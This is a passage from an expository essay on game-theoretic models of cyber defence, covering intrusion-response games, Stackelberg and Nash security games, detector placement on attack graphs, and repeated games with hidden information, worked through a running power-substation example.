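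At each step, both players choose "stop" or "continue" at the same time. The attacker can stop twice, first to begin its intrusion and then to end it. The defender can stop a fixed number of times, and each stop triggers the next defensive measure on a list. Hammar's experiments use seven measures, starting with revoking user certificates and ending with blocking the network's gateway entirely. Both players know how many measures remain. At each step of an intrusion, the defences halt it with some probability, which rises with every measure taken. The game ends when the defences halt the intrusion, the attacker stops a second time, or the defender uses its last measure.

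In this zero-sum game, the defender receives a reward for taking a measure during an intrusion and a penalty for taking one when there is no intrusion. It also receives a penalty for every step of an intrusion during which it does nothing. Hammar divides the reward and penalty for a measure by the number of measures remaining, so with seven available, the penalty for the first false alarm is a seventh of the penalty for the last.

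The signal is a weighted count of the alerts from an intrusion detection system over 30 seconds. Ordinary customers set off alerts too, so no count proves an intrusion. Hammar built a virtual copy of the network, with simulated customers and attacks, and recorded 23,000 of these intervals to find out how likely each count is. The counts with and without an intrusion overlap heavily below about 5,000, but very high counts are more likely during an intrusion.

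The defender then updates its belief with a longer version of Bayes' rule. Write *b*(*s*) for its belief that the state is *s*, *i* for its own last move, *j* for the attacker's, and *o* for the signal. The new belief is

*b′*(*s′*) = *z*(*o* | *s′*) × Σ *b*(*s*) × *π*(*j* | *s*, *b*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *i*, *j*) / *C*

The sum runs over the possible previous states *s* and attacker moves *j*. *P* is the transition probability from Shapley's recursion, *z* is the probability of the signal in the new state, and *C* is the number that makes the beliefs add up to one. The attacker's strategy, *π*, is the probability that the attacker makes move *j* in state *s* when the defender's belief is *b*.

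So the defender cannot interpret the alerts without assuming something about the attacker's strategy. But the attacker chooses its strategy in response to the defence, which depends on the defender's belief. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium resolves this circularity. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response from every point in the game onwards, and the defender's belief comes from applying Bayes' rule to the attacker's actual strategy. Hammar proves that the intrusion-response game has at least one such equilibrium.

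### Thresholds

Hammar also proves that the defender has a best response to any fixed attacker strategy that consists of one threshold for each number of measures remaining. The main condition is that a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. The defender takes the next measure if its belief in an intrusion has reached the threshold and waits otherwise. The thresholds never fall as the measures run out, so the defender needs at least as much evidence to block the gateway as to revoke a few certificates.

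A similar result holds for the attacker if we also assume that it always begins an intrusion when the defender is certain none is under way. Against a defender who uses thresholds, the attacker has a best response that starts an intrusion only while the defender's suspicion is low and abandons it when suspicion gets too high.

These results concern best responses to a given opponent, and equilibrium strategies may be more complicated. In the North and South example, if a high-access attacker were sure to strike North, the utility's best response would be a threshold rule, guarding South when the belief is below 0.375 and North when it is above. But if the utility always guarded North above the threshold, the attacker would switch to South. In equilibrium, the utility therefore has to randomize above the threshold, using its 5-to-3 odds. Hammar's computed defence likewise chooses at random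 among several sets of thresholds.

The condition on the alerts seems reasonable for this network. It amounts to about 241 million inequalities between the fitted probabilities. Hammar reports that almost all of them hold, although the theorem requires all of them to hold.

Hammar tested the computed defence against two fixed rules, one that took a measure after any alert and one that followed the recommendations of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. As the attacker adapted, both fixed rules did worse, while the computed defence improved. The computed defence performed about equally well in simulation and on the virtual copy of the network. Hammar considered a trial on the real network unsafe.

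The attacker does best in this game when the defender puts the chance of an intrusion at around 25%. Hammar suggests that the attacker benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but a more suspicious defender might use up its defensive measures before the attack begins. If the defender is certain of an intrusion, the attacker can only quit, and the value of the game is zero.

Hammar shows that in any one-sided game of this kind, the value measured in losses is a curve that never bends upwards as the belief changes. The formula min(100*p*, 37.5) is a simple case. Because of this shape, a signal cannot raise the expected loss when both sides play optimally. In the example, the belief is 0.6 after an alert and 0.1 after silence. Weighted by how often each occurs, these beliefs average to the prior of 0.2, but the losses average only 15.5 MW, compared with 20 MW without the signal.

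### Why let the attacker see everything?

Hammar gives two reasons for assuming an all-seeing attacker. The first is that some attackers are insiders. The thesis cites the 2015 attack in Ukraine as an example, but that case fits only loosely, since E-ISAC and SANS describe the attackers as outsiders. The second and better reason is caution, which is also why Brown and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker. A defence that succeeds against an all-seeing attacker will also succeed against one who sees less. Khakpour and Parker (2022) make this point in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*, which uses the same one-sided assumption to find defences for networks described by attack graphs.

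Assuming that the attacker sees every alert also simplifies the mathematics. The attacker can then calculate the defender's belief exactly, so a single belief summarises the uncertainty in the game. If the attacker couldn't see the alerts, it would need a belief about the defender's belief, the defender would need a belief about that, and so on.

Even this attacker doesn't see the defender's current move, so tonight's die roll stays secret.

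Under this assumption, the defender may prepare for an attacker that knows more than the real one does. The 15.5 MW loss was calculated for an attacker that knows whether the alarm has sounded. If the attacker doesn't know, the utility can use the alarm as a secret source of randomness, guarding North after every alert and South otherwise. An attacker with high access would then find North guarded 60% of the time. It would still strike North, where the expected loss is 40 MW, compared with 36 MW at South. An attacker with low access would find South unguarded 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 6 MW. The overall expected loss would be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 6 = 12.8 MW.

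| Defence after an alert (the guard is at South otherwise) | Expected loss if the attacker cannot see alerts | Expected loss if the attacker sees alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Guard North with probability 5/8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Always guard North | 12.8 | 20.0 |

If the alerts are secret, the cautious defence loses 2.7 MW more than the bolder one. If intruders can read the alerts, the bolder defence loses 4.5 MW more, which cancels the whole benefit of the alarm. A utility with these figures should probably choose the cautious defence unless it is fairly confident that intruders cannot read its alarm system.

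A bigger drawback is that an attacker who always knows the true state of the system cannot be deceived, so a decoy computer or a bluff about the quality of the defences has no effect. A model meant to assess deception has to let the defender have secrets as well.

### Secrets on both sides

In *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2018) model a defender who follows suspicious data through a computer system and inspects it at chosen points unknown to the attacker. Only the attacker knows which stage its attack has reached, and hence which targets it is after. The game isn't zero-sum, because each side has costs that are not gains for the other.

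In Huang and Zhu's game, each player has a type. The user is either legitimate or an attacker, and the defender is either sophisticated or primitive. A sophisticated defender is better at catching attacks. Each player knows its own type and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the other's at each stage. Both players know the user's access level, meaning where in the system the user is, but the defender doesn't know whether the user is legitimate.

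This means that any defensive measure may inconvenience honest users. Huang and Zhu set their game in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant used as a standard test case for industrial control, and divide it into three stages. First, the user contacts an ordinary employee, a manager or a fictitious member of staff, while the defender decides whom to train to spot suspicious messages. The user may then ask for greater privileges, which the defender can permit or restrict. In the last stage, the user sends encrypted or unencrypted commands to the plant's sensors, and the defender chooses between selective monitoring and a more expensive complete check. An attacker who gets this far can falsify sensor readings and make the plant less profitable without setting off an alarm, and can cause greater losses if it has obtained more privileges.

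The results suggest that a primitive defender can benefit from bluffing. At the final stage, the attacker attacks less often once it thinks the defender is more likely to be sophisticated than primitive. A primitive defender can then save money on monitoring and do as well as a sophisticated one. Over the whole game, though, a sophisticated defender's payoff is up to 56% higher than a primitive one's. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raises the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowers the attacker's by up to 38%.

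Huang and Zhu also measure how much the defender loses by not knowing the user's type. A sophisticated defender facing a well-informed attacker loses $55,570 this way if the attacker knows the defender's type and $35,570 if it doesn't. Keeping its own type secret therefore reduces the defender's loss by 36%. (Huang and Zhu call this a reduction of 64%, but 64% is the share that remains.) The defender does best when both types are public, so it gains more from identifying the attacker than from hiding its own type.

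The plant's operating losses come from a detailed simulation, but the modellers chose many of the other payoffs, such as the penalty for a failed attack. Huang and Zhu say the main challenge of their approach is identifying payoffs and feasible actions. The percentages are also the largest effects they found, so they are better evidence that deception can matter than of how much a real plant would save.

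In *A Stochastic Game-Theoretic Model for Smart Grid Communication Networks*, He and de Meer (2017) instead assume that neither player knows the state, and both update a common belief about how a multistage attack is going. He's thesis, *Threat Assessment for Multistage Cyber Attacks in Smart Grid Communication Networks* (2017), bases the payoffs of such a game on a model of cascading failures, in which damage to the communication network spreads to the power grid and back.

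An attacker could well be unsure of its own access. For example, it might have reached the control network without knowing whether the breakers at North will respond to its commands. However, a common belief is easiest to justify when both sides have the same evidence, and an attacker who remembers its own moves will usually have more than the defender.

The difference matters in the running example. If neither side knows whether the attacker can strike North, an attempt on North when it is unguarded has an expected loss of 100*p*, and the general formula from the one-move game gives a value of 100*p* × 60/(100*p* + 60). If both sides know the access level, the utility loses nothing to a low-access attacker and 37.5 MW to a high-access one, or 37.5*p* on average. The expected losses in MW are:

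| Probability of high access | Both sides know the access level | Neither side knows | Only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.375 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 37.5 |
| 0.6 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

With a prior of 0.2, the attacker gains 5 MW from knowing its own access. An attacker that doesn't know its access will waste some of its strikes on a station it cannot reach, and the utility can guard North one night in four instead of never. This knowledge is worth most, about 14 MW, at a prior of 0.375, where the utility is about to change its defence.

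## What equilibrium and maximin defence guarantee

A maximin defence comes with a promise about its worst case. If *x*₀ is a maximin defence and *V* is the value of the game, then

*L*(*x*₀, *y*) ≤ *V* for every attacker strategy *y*

In the staged game that begins in the office network, no intruder can raise the average loss above 12.5 MW, even one who knows the probabilities with which the utility chooses its defences at both stages.

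The guarantee covers only the moves in the model. If the attacker in the one-move game can strike both stations on the same night, the utility saves only the station it guards. It loses 60 MW when it guards North and 100 MW when it guards South. If it still guards North over South at 5-to-3 odds, it loses 75 MW on average, twice the supposed maximum. Had the utility included the double strike in its model, it would guard North every night and lose 60 MW.

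A maximin defence also does little to exploit a weak opponent. Against the 5-to-3 odds, an attacker who strikes North every night causes the same average loss of 37.5 MW as one who mixes perfectly, although a utility that noticed the habit could guard North and lose nothing. Some mistakes do help the defender. If the utility had a third station supplying 20 MW, a maximin defence would never guard it, because a strike there would cause a loss of less than 37.5 MW even with the station unguarded. An attacker who struck it anyway would cause 17.5 MW less loss on average.

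### Why equilibrium and maximin defences coincide

Nash's result that the two ideas agree in zero-sum games has a short proof. Suppose *x*₀ and *y*₀ form an equilibrium. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so for every other defence *x* and attack *y*,

*L*(*x*₀, *y*) ≤ *L*(*x*₀, *y*₀) ≤ *L*(*x*, *y*₀)

The left half means that no attack does more damage against *x*₀ than the middle number, so that number is the worst-case loss for *x*₀. The right half means that every other defence loses at least that much against *y*₀, so no defence has a smaller worst-case loss, and *x*₀ is therefore a maximin defence.

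Conversely, a maximin defence and an attack with the best guarantee for the attacker form an equilibrium. By the minimax theorem, the defence keeps the loss at or below some number *V*, and the attack keeps it at or above the same *V*. The loss is therefore exactly *V* when the two are played together, and neither player can improve on it alone.

Equilibria in these games are therefore interchangeable, meaning that a defence from one equilibrium and an attack from another also form an equilibrium, with the same expected loss. In the game with hidden access, if the probability of high access is exactly 0.375, the utility can guard North with any probability from 0 to 5/8 and expect to lose 37.5 MW. It doesn't have to guess which of these defences the attacker expects.

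The argument assumes a finite game, because von Neumann's theorem applies to a table with finitely many rows and columns. For a staged game, each row is a complete plan for every situation that could arise, and a mixed strategy picks one row at random before play begins. A real utility would rather randomise at each stage. Harold Kuhn proved that the two methods are equivalent if the players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have learned or done. Kartik and Nayyar (2019) point out in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* that an equilibrium in which players randomise at each stage must exist if both have perfect recall, but may not exist otherwise.

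An equilibrium may not exist if the utility forgets its own earlier choices. Suppose protecting a station takes both a day crew and a night crew, and each crew rolls its own die to choose a station without learning the other's result. Their best strategy is for each to choose North with probability 0.68, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 53.8 MW. They go to different stations 44% of the time and protect neither. An attacker who has to commit first can guarantee an expected loss of only 37.5 MW. Because the two guarantees differ, there is no equilibrium. If the crews share one roll, both sides can guarantee 37.5 MW.

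Hidden access alone doesn't create a gap between the maximin and minimax values. Kartik and Nayyar prove that the game has a value when one player has complete information and the other has only part of it. In their model the defender is better informed, but the result also holds with the roles reversed.

### When the game is not zero-sum

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, remark that general statements about the properties of equilibria are possible only for limited classes of games, including games between two directly opposed players. In other games, equilibria need not be interchangeable. For example, two operators who must use the same radio channel are in equilibrium if both choose channel 1 or both choose channel 2, but they cannot talk to each other if one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second.

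An equilibrium defence can also fail to guarantee its expected payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a game with one guard and three targets that the attacker values equally. The defender earns 1, 2 or 3 points for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing for a miss. In equilibrium, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3, the attacker chooses them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the defender expects 6/11 of a point, or about 0.55. But the attacker can go for the first target every time without lowering its own payoff, and the defender's average then drops to 0.33. The maximin defence guards the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 and earns an average of 0.55 whatever the attacker does. A cautious defender would therefore choose it, even though it isn't an equilibrium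 defence.

For staged games with private information that are not zero-sum, modellers usually look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Hammar also uses for a zero-sum game. Huang and Zhu point out that its strategies must be best responses even in states that equilibrium play would never reach. This rules out strategies that rely on threats a player would not want to carry out. Finding the strategies and beliefs together is awkward because, as *Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks* explains, the strategies are computed backwards from the last stage, while the beliefs are updated forwards from the prior.

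Bayes' rule is undefined after an event that should have had probability zero. Huang and Zhu reset the belief to the prior in that case. In the running example, a utility that had raised its belief in high access from 0.2 to 0.6 after an alert would go back to 0.2 and send its guard to South. If it kept its latest belief, it would stay with the 5-to-3 odds. Outside zero-sum games, the choice of rule can affect which equilibria exist and what each side gets. In a zero-sum game, a Nash defence may respond badly to a move that no sensible attacker would make, but its expected loss from the start still cannot exceed the game's value.

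Huang and Zhu present their equilibrium as a prediction of what both sides will do. A maximin defence limits the expected loss whatever the attacker does, so it doesn't depend on such a prediction.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker may know nothing about the defence, know the defender's probabilities, or know where the guard actually is. In the one-move game, the utility's best defence depends on which of these is true:

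| What the attacker knows | Best defence | Expected loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it assumes both guard positions are equally likely | Always guard North | 0 |
| Nothing, but it reasons through the game | Guard North with probability 5/8 | 37.5 |
| The probabilities | Guard North with probability 5/8 | 37.5 |
| The actual position | Always guard North | 60 |

An attacker who thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either station will strike North, where it expects to cut 50 MW instead of 30, so a guard posted there always catches it. But always guarding North loses 60 MW to an attacker who anticipates this and strikes South. Choosing the guard's position at random, with 5-to-3 odds in favour of North, loses an average of 37.5 MW if the attacker can't see the guard, and 75 MW if it can and strikes the other station. If the position leaks on some nights, the utility should keep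 choosing at random as long as leaks occur on less than 60% of nights. Above that, it should always guard North.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after observing the commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues stress that observing the probabilities of possible deployments is different from observing the actual deployment. In the one-sided games of the previous section, the attacker's "only uncertainty" is the defender's current move (*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, 2019).

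In a zero-sum game, publishing the probabilities does not hurt the defender, and in other games it can help. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a player who publicly commits to choosing between two moves with equal odds earns 2.5 points, compared with 1 in the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The commitment makes the opponent willing to choose the reply that the first player prefers. Without it, the opponent would expect the first player to choose the move that is always better for the first player, and would reply to that move.

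Police at Los Angeles International Airport used the ARMOR program to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar program, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Both programs were designed for attackers who watch long enough to learn the probabilities. If the attackers don't watch, a simultaneous game may be the better model, and its equilibrium probabilities could be different.

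Korzhyk and colleagues proved that a defender often does not have to choose between a Stackelberg and a Nash defence. Their security games need not be zero-sum, but guarding a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. If the attacker strikes only one target, the Nash equilibria are interchangeable. If, in addition, any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, every optimal Stackelberg defence is also a Nash defence. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's and shows that the resulting zero-sum game has the same equilibrium defences as the original. Airport checkpoints meet the coverage condition because each covers a single target, but air marshals do not because they must fly complete tours.

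When guards can cover only fixed groups of targets, the difference can be large. In one example, a guard covers either the first two targets or the last two. The attacker has no interest in the last two, so in a simultaneous game the defender always covers the first pair. The attacker then strikes the second target, and the defender gets −2 points. If the attacker can see the odds of each pair being covered, the defender covers each pair half the time. This makes the first target as attractive to the attacker as the second, and an attack on the first leaves the defender with 9.5 points.

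To see how common such conflicts are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. When the attacker struck one target, the Stackelberg defence failed to be a Nash defence in fewer than 6% of the games, and in none once the guards had enough possible schedules. When the attacker struck two or three targets at once, the two defences often differed. Choosing a defence against a coordinated attack on several substations therefore needs more care, unless the game is zero-sum.

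One of their examples has an attacker who strikes two of three targets, and a defender with one guard. An attack on the first target costs the defender 11 points, or 10 if it is guarded. The other two cost 3 points each if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The table gives the defender's expected loss:

| Defence | Attacker sees the odds | Attacker does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg: guard the first target 2/3 of the time and the others 1/6 each | 5.0 | 12.8 |
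| Nash: guard the second and third targets 1/2 each | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Guarding the first target is useful mainly as a deterrent, so it works only if the attacker sees it. (The 5.0 figure assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, which a slight change in the odds can ensure.) A defender unsure whether anyone is watching should probably choose the Stackelberg defence here, because it leaves the defender only 0.3 points worse off if nobody is watching and 7.5 points better off if somebody is.

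### Placing detectors on an attack graph

Kouam and Rass study how much the attacker's knowledge matters when a defender places detectors on an attack graph. The attacker is already somewhere in the network, and the defender treats every node except the targets as an equally likely starting point. The defender places detectors on a fixed number of nodes, and they catch any intruder who passes through those nodes. The attacker then advances until the defender returns, at a random time. The game is zero-sum, and the payoff is the attacker's chance of reaching a target before the defender returns.

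The model has three versions. In the "Stackelberg" version, the attacker sees where the detectors are. In the "blind" version, the attacker assumes every node is equally likely to have one. In the third, the attacker has some other belief, drawn from a probability distribution that the defender knows and may have shaped by leaking misleading information.

Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, arguing that randomised defences are often hard to put into practice. This makes their Stackelberg version harsher for the defender than the one Korzhyk and colleagues analyse, because an attacker who knows a fixed plan also knows the actual deployment. The blind version is not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender responds optimally to the attacker's route, but the attacker chose that route as if the defender were randomising with equal odds. The resulting placement guarantees nothing against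 an attacker who guesses better.

#### Results on three networks

Kouam and Rass tested the placements on attack graphs for two robots and a computer network, with the attacker taking an average of two steps between the defender's returns. They compared the placements with guarding the shortest attack path and with placing detectors at random.

- The graph for MARA, a modular robot arm, has 9 nodes and 9 edges. The optimal detectors sit close to the targets and do better than both simpler rules.
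- The graph for MiR100, a robot that moves goods around warehouses and factories, has 16 nodes and 24 edges. With five detectors, the attacker's chance of success is 0.025 under the optimal placement and 0.167 under the shortest-path rule. Random placement gives the attacker about twice the optimal figure on average.
- The graph for Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application, has 33 nodes and 57 edges. The optimal placement reduces the attacker's chance from about 0.375 with one detector to 0.09 with five, compared with 0.275 for the shortest-path rule.

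On the MiR100 graph, the recommended nodes are the same in all three versions of the model. Many routes pass through a few bottlenecks, so the attacker has little use for information about the defence. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack and no single bottleneck, and the recommended placements differ across the three versions. A defender might therefore look for bottlenecks before spending much effort estimating what the attacker knows.

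The gains over the simpler rules are large, but they depend on detectors that never miss. Five detectors also cover a large share of MiR100's 12 non-target nodes. The random rule gives no extra weight to important nodes, so its poor results are not evidence against randomizing with carefully chosen probabilities.

#### A secret coin toss

A six-node example from the same paper shows the effect of such odds. The attacker starts at node A and can reach the target through B, through C, or by a longer route through D and E. It has time to complete a short route with probability 0.80 and the long one with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. Wherever the defender puts it, an attacker who knows its location succeeds with probability 0.80, because at least one short route is open.

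If the defender tosses a coin to choose between B and C and keeps the result secret, either short route succeeds with probability 0.40, and the long route still succeeds with probability only 0.35. This halves the attacker's best chance, even if the attacker knows about the coin toss. No other odds do better, because moving any probability to D or E makes at least one short route safer for the attacker. If the detector missed one intruder in ten, the attacker's best chance would rise to 0.44.

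If the result of the toss leaks, the attacker's chance returns to 0.80, which is no worse than with a fixed placement. Airport police have randomised even cumbersome defences such as road checkpoints, so the objection that randomised defences are hard to carry out seems weak here.

Kouam and Rass instead propose to mislead the attacker, but their example contains a slip. The attacker believes B is slightly more likely than C to have the detector, but takes the route through B, although by their formula it should take C. The example works if the two beliefs are swapped. The attacker then thinks B is the safer route, the defender puts the detector there, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 0.80 to zero.

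If the attacker sees through the bluff and goes through C, its chance is 0.80 again. The bluff therefore beats the coin toss only if it works more than half the time. Kouam and Rass prove that planning for a known distribution of beliefs never does worse, on average, than planning for an attacker who sees everything. The proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow that distribution, and a defender could hardly check whether they do.

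### A guarantee that depends on the prior

With hidden access, the value of the game is an average over the access levels the attacker might have. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write it this way for an attacker who knows both the true state and the defender's probabilities. For the utility, a single stage becomes

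*V*(*p*) = min over *x* of [ *p* × (worst loss with high access) + (1 − *p*) × (worst loss with low access) ]

where *p* is the prior probability of high access, and each worst loss is the most that an attacker with that access can cause against defence *x*.

The utility's expected loss of 20 MW at *p* = 0.2 therefore does not cap the loss against every attacker. If half of all attackers had high access, always guarding South would lose 50 MW on average. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, describe the optimal strategies in such games as robust against a worst-case opponent with perfect information. This holds whatever the opponent does or observes, but the prior *p* is still an assumption.

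The detector placements have the same weakness, because the defender gives every starting point equal weight. An average success rate of 0.025 over 12 starting points could mean that the attacker never succeeds from eleven of them but has a 30% chance from the twelfth.

A prior-free defence minimises the worst loss over all access levels. For the utility, this means guarding North five times in eight, which limits the expected loss to 37.5 MW whichever kind of access the attacker has. If the prior of 0.2 is right, this expected loss is 17.5 MW higher than under the defence based on that prior. The prior-free defence gives the lower expected loss when the true probability of high access is above 0.375.

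Minimising regret is a compromise between the two. Regret is the difference between the expected loss and what the utility would have lost if it had known the access level and played optimally, which is 37.5 MW for high access and zero for low. Kouam and Rass cite earlier work that places sensors this way when the attacker's aims are uncertain. For the utility, the largest possible regret is smallest, at 23.4 MW, if it guards North 39% of the time:

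| Defence | Loss with high access (MW) | Loss with low access (MW) | Average at *p* = 0.2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the prior: always guard South | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Smallest worst regret: guard North 39% of the time | 60.9 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| Prior-free: guard North 62.5% of the time | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The prior-free approach can also waste information. The alarm system that reduced the expected loss from 20 MW to 15.5 MW does not improve the prior-free guarantee if the attacker can see the alerts. An attacker with high access can secure a loss of 37.5 MW with or without an alarm, and the prior-free defence does not account for how rare such attackers may be.

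A utility can often do better by using a range for the prior. If it is confident that between 10% and 30% of intruders have high access, its best defence is to guard South every night, which keeps the average loss to at most 30 MW. The same defence is best for any range that stays below 37.5%. If the range extends higher, the utility can no longer guarantee an average loss below 37.5 MW and should return to its 5-to-3 odds.

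## When an attacker should use hidden access and when it should hold back

An attacker has a reason to keep its access secret after a strike only if it expects to strike again. Only an attacker with high access can hit North, so a strike there reveals that access to the utility. A strike on South keeps the access secret but hits the smaller station. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe the general problem as a trade-off between exploiting information for a short-term gain and concealing it for a long-term advantage.

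### Two strikes

Suppose the attacker strikes on two successive nights. It has high access with probability 0.5, and its access is the same on both nights. Between strikes, the utility repairs any damage and sees which station the attacker targeted, even if the guard stopped the strike. The loss is the total for both nights. An attacker with low access can strike only South, so it strikes there both nights.

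After a first strike on North, the utility knows that the attacker has high access. The second night is then the original game, with an expected loss of 37.5 MW. A first strike on South is harder to interpret, because either kind of attacker might have made it. If *x* is the probability that a high-access attacker strikes North first, Bayes' rule gives

P(high access | first strike on South) = 0.5(1 − *x*) / (1 − 0.5*x*)

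The one-strike formula min(100*p*, 37.5) then gives the expected loss on the second night, with this belief in place of *p*. The table shows the losses for several values of *x*, assuming that the utility knows *x* and defends as well as it can:

| Chance that a high-access attacker strikes North first | Belief in high access after a strike on South | First night (MW) | Second night (MW) | Total (MW) |
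|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 20 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 26.56 | 64.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 18.75 | 48.75 |

Complete secrecy is the worst of these plans, because if no attacker ever strikes North on the first night, the utility guards South and loses nothing until the second night. Always striking North first is also a mistake, since a strike on South would then prove that access was low. The attacker does best with *x* = 3/4. After a strike on South, the utility then puts the probability of high access at 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.375, so it guards South on the second night. A high-access attacker that struck South first can then hit North unopposed.

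The utility's best defence follows from what the attacker gives up by showing its access. A high-access attacker can expect 100 MW on the second night if it struck South first, but only 37.5 MW if it struck North. Revealing its access therefore costs it 62.5 MW. The utility wants to make the two first strikes equally good overall, so North has to be better than South by exactly that amount on the first night. If *g* is the probability of guarding North,

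100(1 − *g*) − 60*g* = 62.5, which gives *g* = 15/64, or about 0.23.

On the second night, the utility always guards South if the attacker struck South, and returns to its 5-to-3 odds in favour of North if the attacker struck North. Against this defence, the attacker's possible plans have these expected losses:

| Access | Plan | First night (MW) | Second night (MW) | Total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
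| High | North, then either station | 76.56 | 37.5 | 114.06 |
| High | South, then North | 14.06 | 100 | 114.06 |
| High | South twice | 14.06 | 0 | 14.06 |
| Low | South twice | 14.06 | 0 | 14.06 |

The attacker can take at most 114.06 MW with high access or 14.06 MW with low access, which average 64.06 MW at even odds. The attacker can guarantee this average by setting *x* = 3/4. The first strike then falls on North with probability 3/8 overall, so the utility loses 37.5 MW on the first night wherever it puts the guard. On the second night it loses at least 37.5 MW after a strike on North and at least 20 MW after a strike on South, which adds at least 3/8 × 37.5 + 5/8 × 20 = 26.56 MW. Since both sides can guarantee 64.06 MW, that is the value of the game.

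A utility that used its 5-to-3 odds on both nights would lose 75 MW. It would lose the same amount with its best defence if it couldn't see which station the attacker struck first. Seeing the first strike therefore reduces its loss by about 11 MW.

The utility leaves North unguarded more than three nights in four, even though half of all attackers can strike it. Those attackers already have a reason to avoid North on the first night, because a strike would reveal their access, so the utility needs less guarding there to deter them.

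### How suspicion changes the first strike

The value of the two-night game for any prior *p* is

*V*₂(*p*) = min(137.5*p*, 14.06 + 100*p*, 75)

The first expression applies when *p* is below 0.375, and the last when it is above about 0.61. One example from each range shows how both sides change their play:

| Probability of high access | Chance that a high-access attacker strikes North first | Chance that the utility guards North first | Total loss (MW) | Total if the utility cannot see the first strike (MW) |
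|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 64.06 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.625 | 75 | 75 |

An attacker with high access should use it immediately if the utility thinks high access is unlikely. The utility will leave North open, so the attacker can take 100 MW on the first night and still expect 37.5 MW on the second, compared with 100 MW in total if it waits. The more the utility suspects high access, the more reason the attacker has to mix in strikes on South. If the prior probability of high access is 0.7, the utility's belief in high access stays above 0.375 even after a first strike on South, so observing the first strike does not reduce the utility's expected loss.

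In this example, the prospect of a second night doesn't change how often a high-access attacker strikes North on the first, so the probabilities in the table are the same as in the one-strike game. The utility, however, has to change its own probabilities.

The defence designed for a prior of 0.5 also does worse if high access is more common than assumed. Its expected loss is 14.06 MW plus 100 MW times the true probability of high access, so it would lose 94.06 MW on average if 80% of attackers had high access. The prior-free defence, which repeats the 5-to-3 odds, has an expected loss of 75 MW whatever the true probability, so it is the better choice if that probability is above about 0.61.

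### Aumann and Maschler's theory

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces the general theory of such games to Cold War work on arms control negotiations by Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns between 1965 and 1968. They did the work under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to the publisher's abstract of Aumann's collected papers, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. A country might not know what weapons its rival had, but it could get clues from how the rival negotiated.

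Renault (2018), in the encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the standard model. One of several payoff tables is drawn at random, and only one player learns which. The two players then play the game in that table repeatedly. Both see every move, but the uninformed player doesn't necessarily see the payoffs. Each cares about the average payoff over a very long time. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, recount Aumann and Maschler's reasons for using this average. The players may not know how long the game will last, and a strategy that is nearly optimal in every sufficiently long game can serve as a rule of thumb.

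The theory starts from what the informed player could get by ignoring its information. If it plays the same way whichever table chance has picked, its moves reveal nothing, and both players are in effect playing a single game whose payoffs are the averages of those in the possible tables. This is called the non-revealing game, and *u*(*p*) is its value when the uninformed player's belief is *p*.

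The informed player can sometimes improve on *u*(*p*) by releasing some information first. Renault gives an example with two equally likely states, A and B. The informed player chooses a row and wants a high payoff, and the opponent chooses a column. In each cell, the first number applies in state A and the second in state B:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | 2 or −2 |
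| **Bottom** | 4 or 0 | 0 or 4 | −2 or 2 |

If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent chooses Middle in A and Left in B, and the payoff is zero. If the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent chooses Right, and the average payoff is also zero. The best plan is to pick Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, then play the chosen row forever. After seeing Top, the opponent believes that the state is A with probability 3/4. The expected payoffs in the three columns are then 3, 1 and 1, so the informed player gets at least 1. The same holds after Bottom, with the states reversed.

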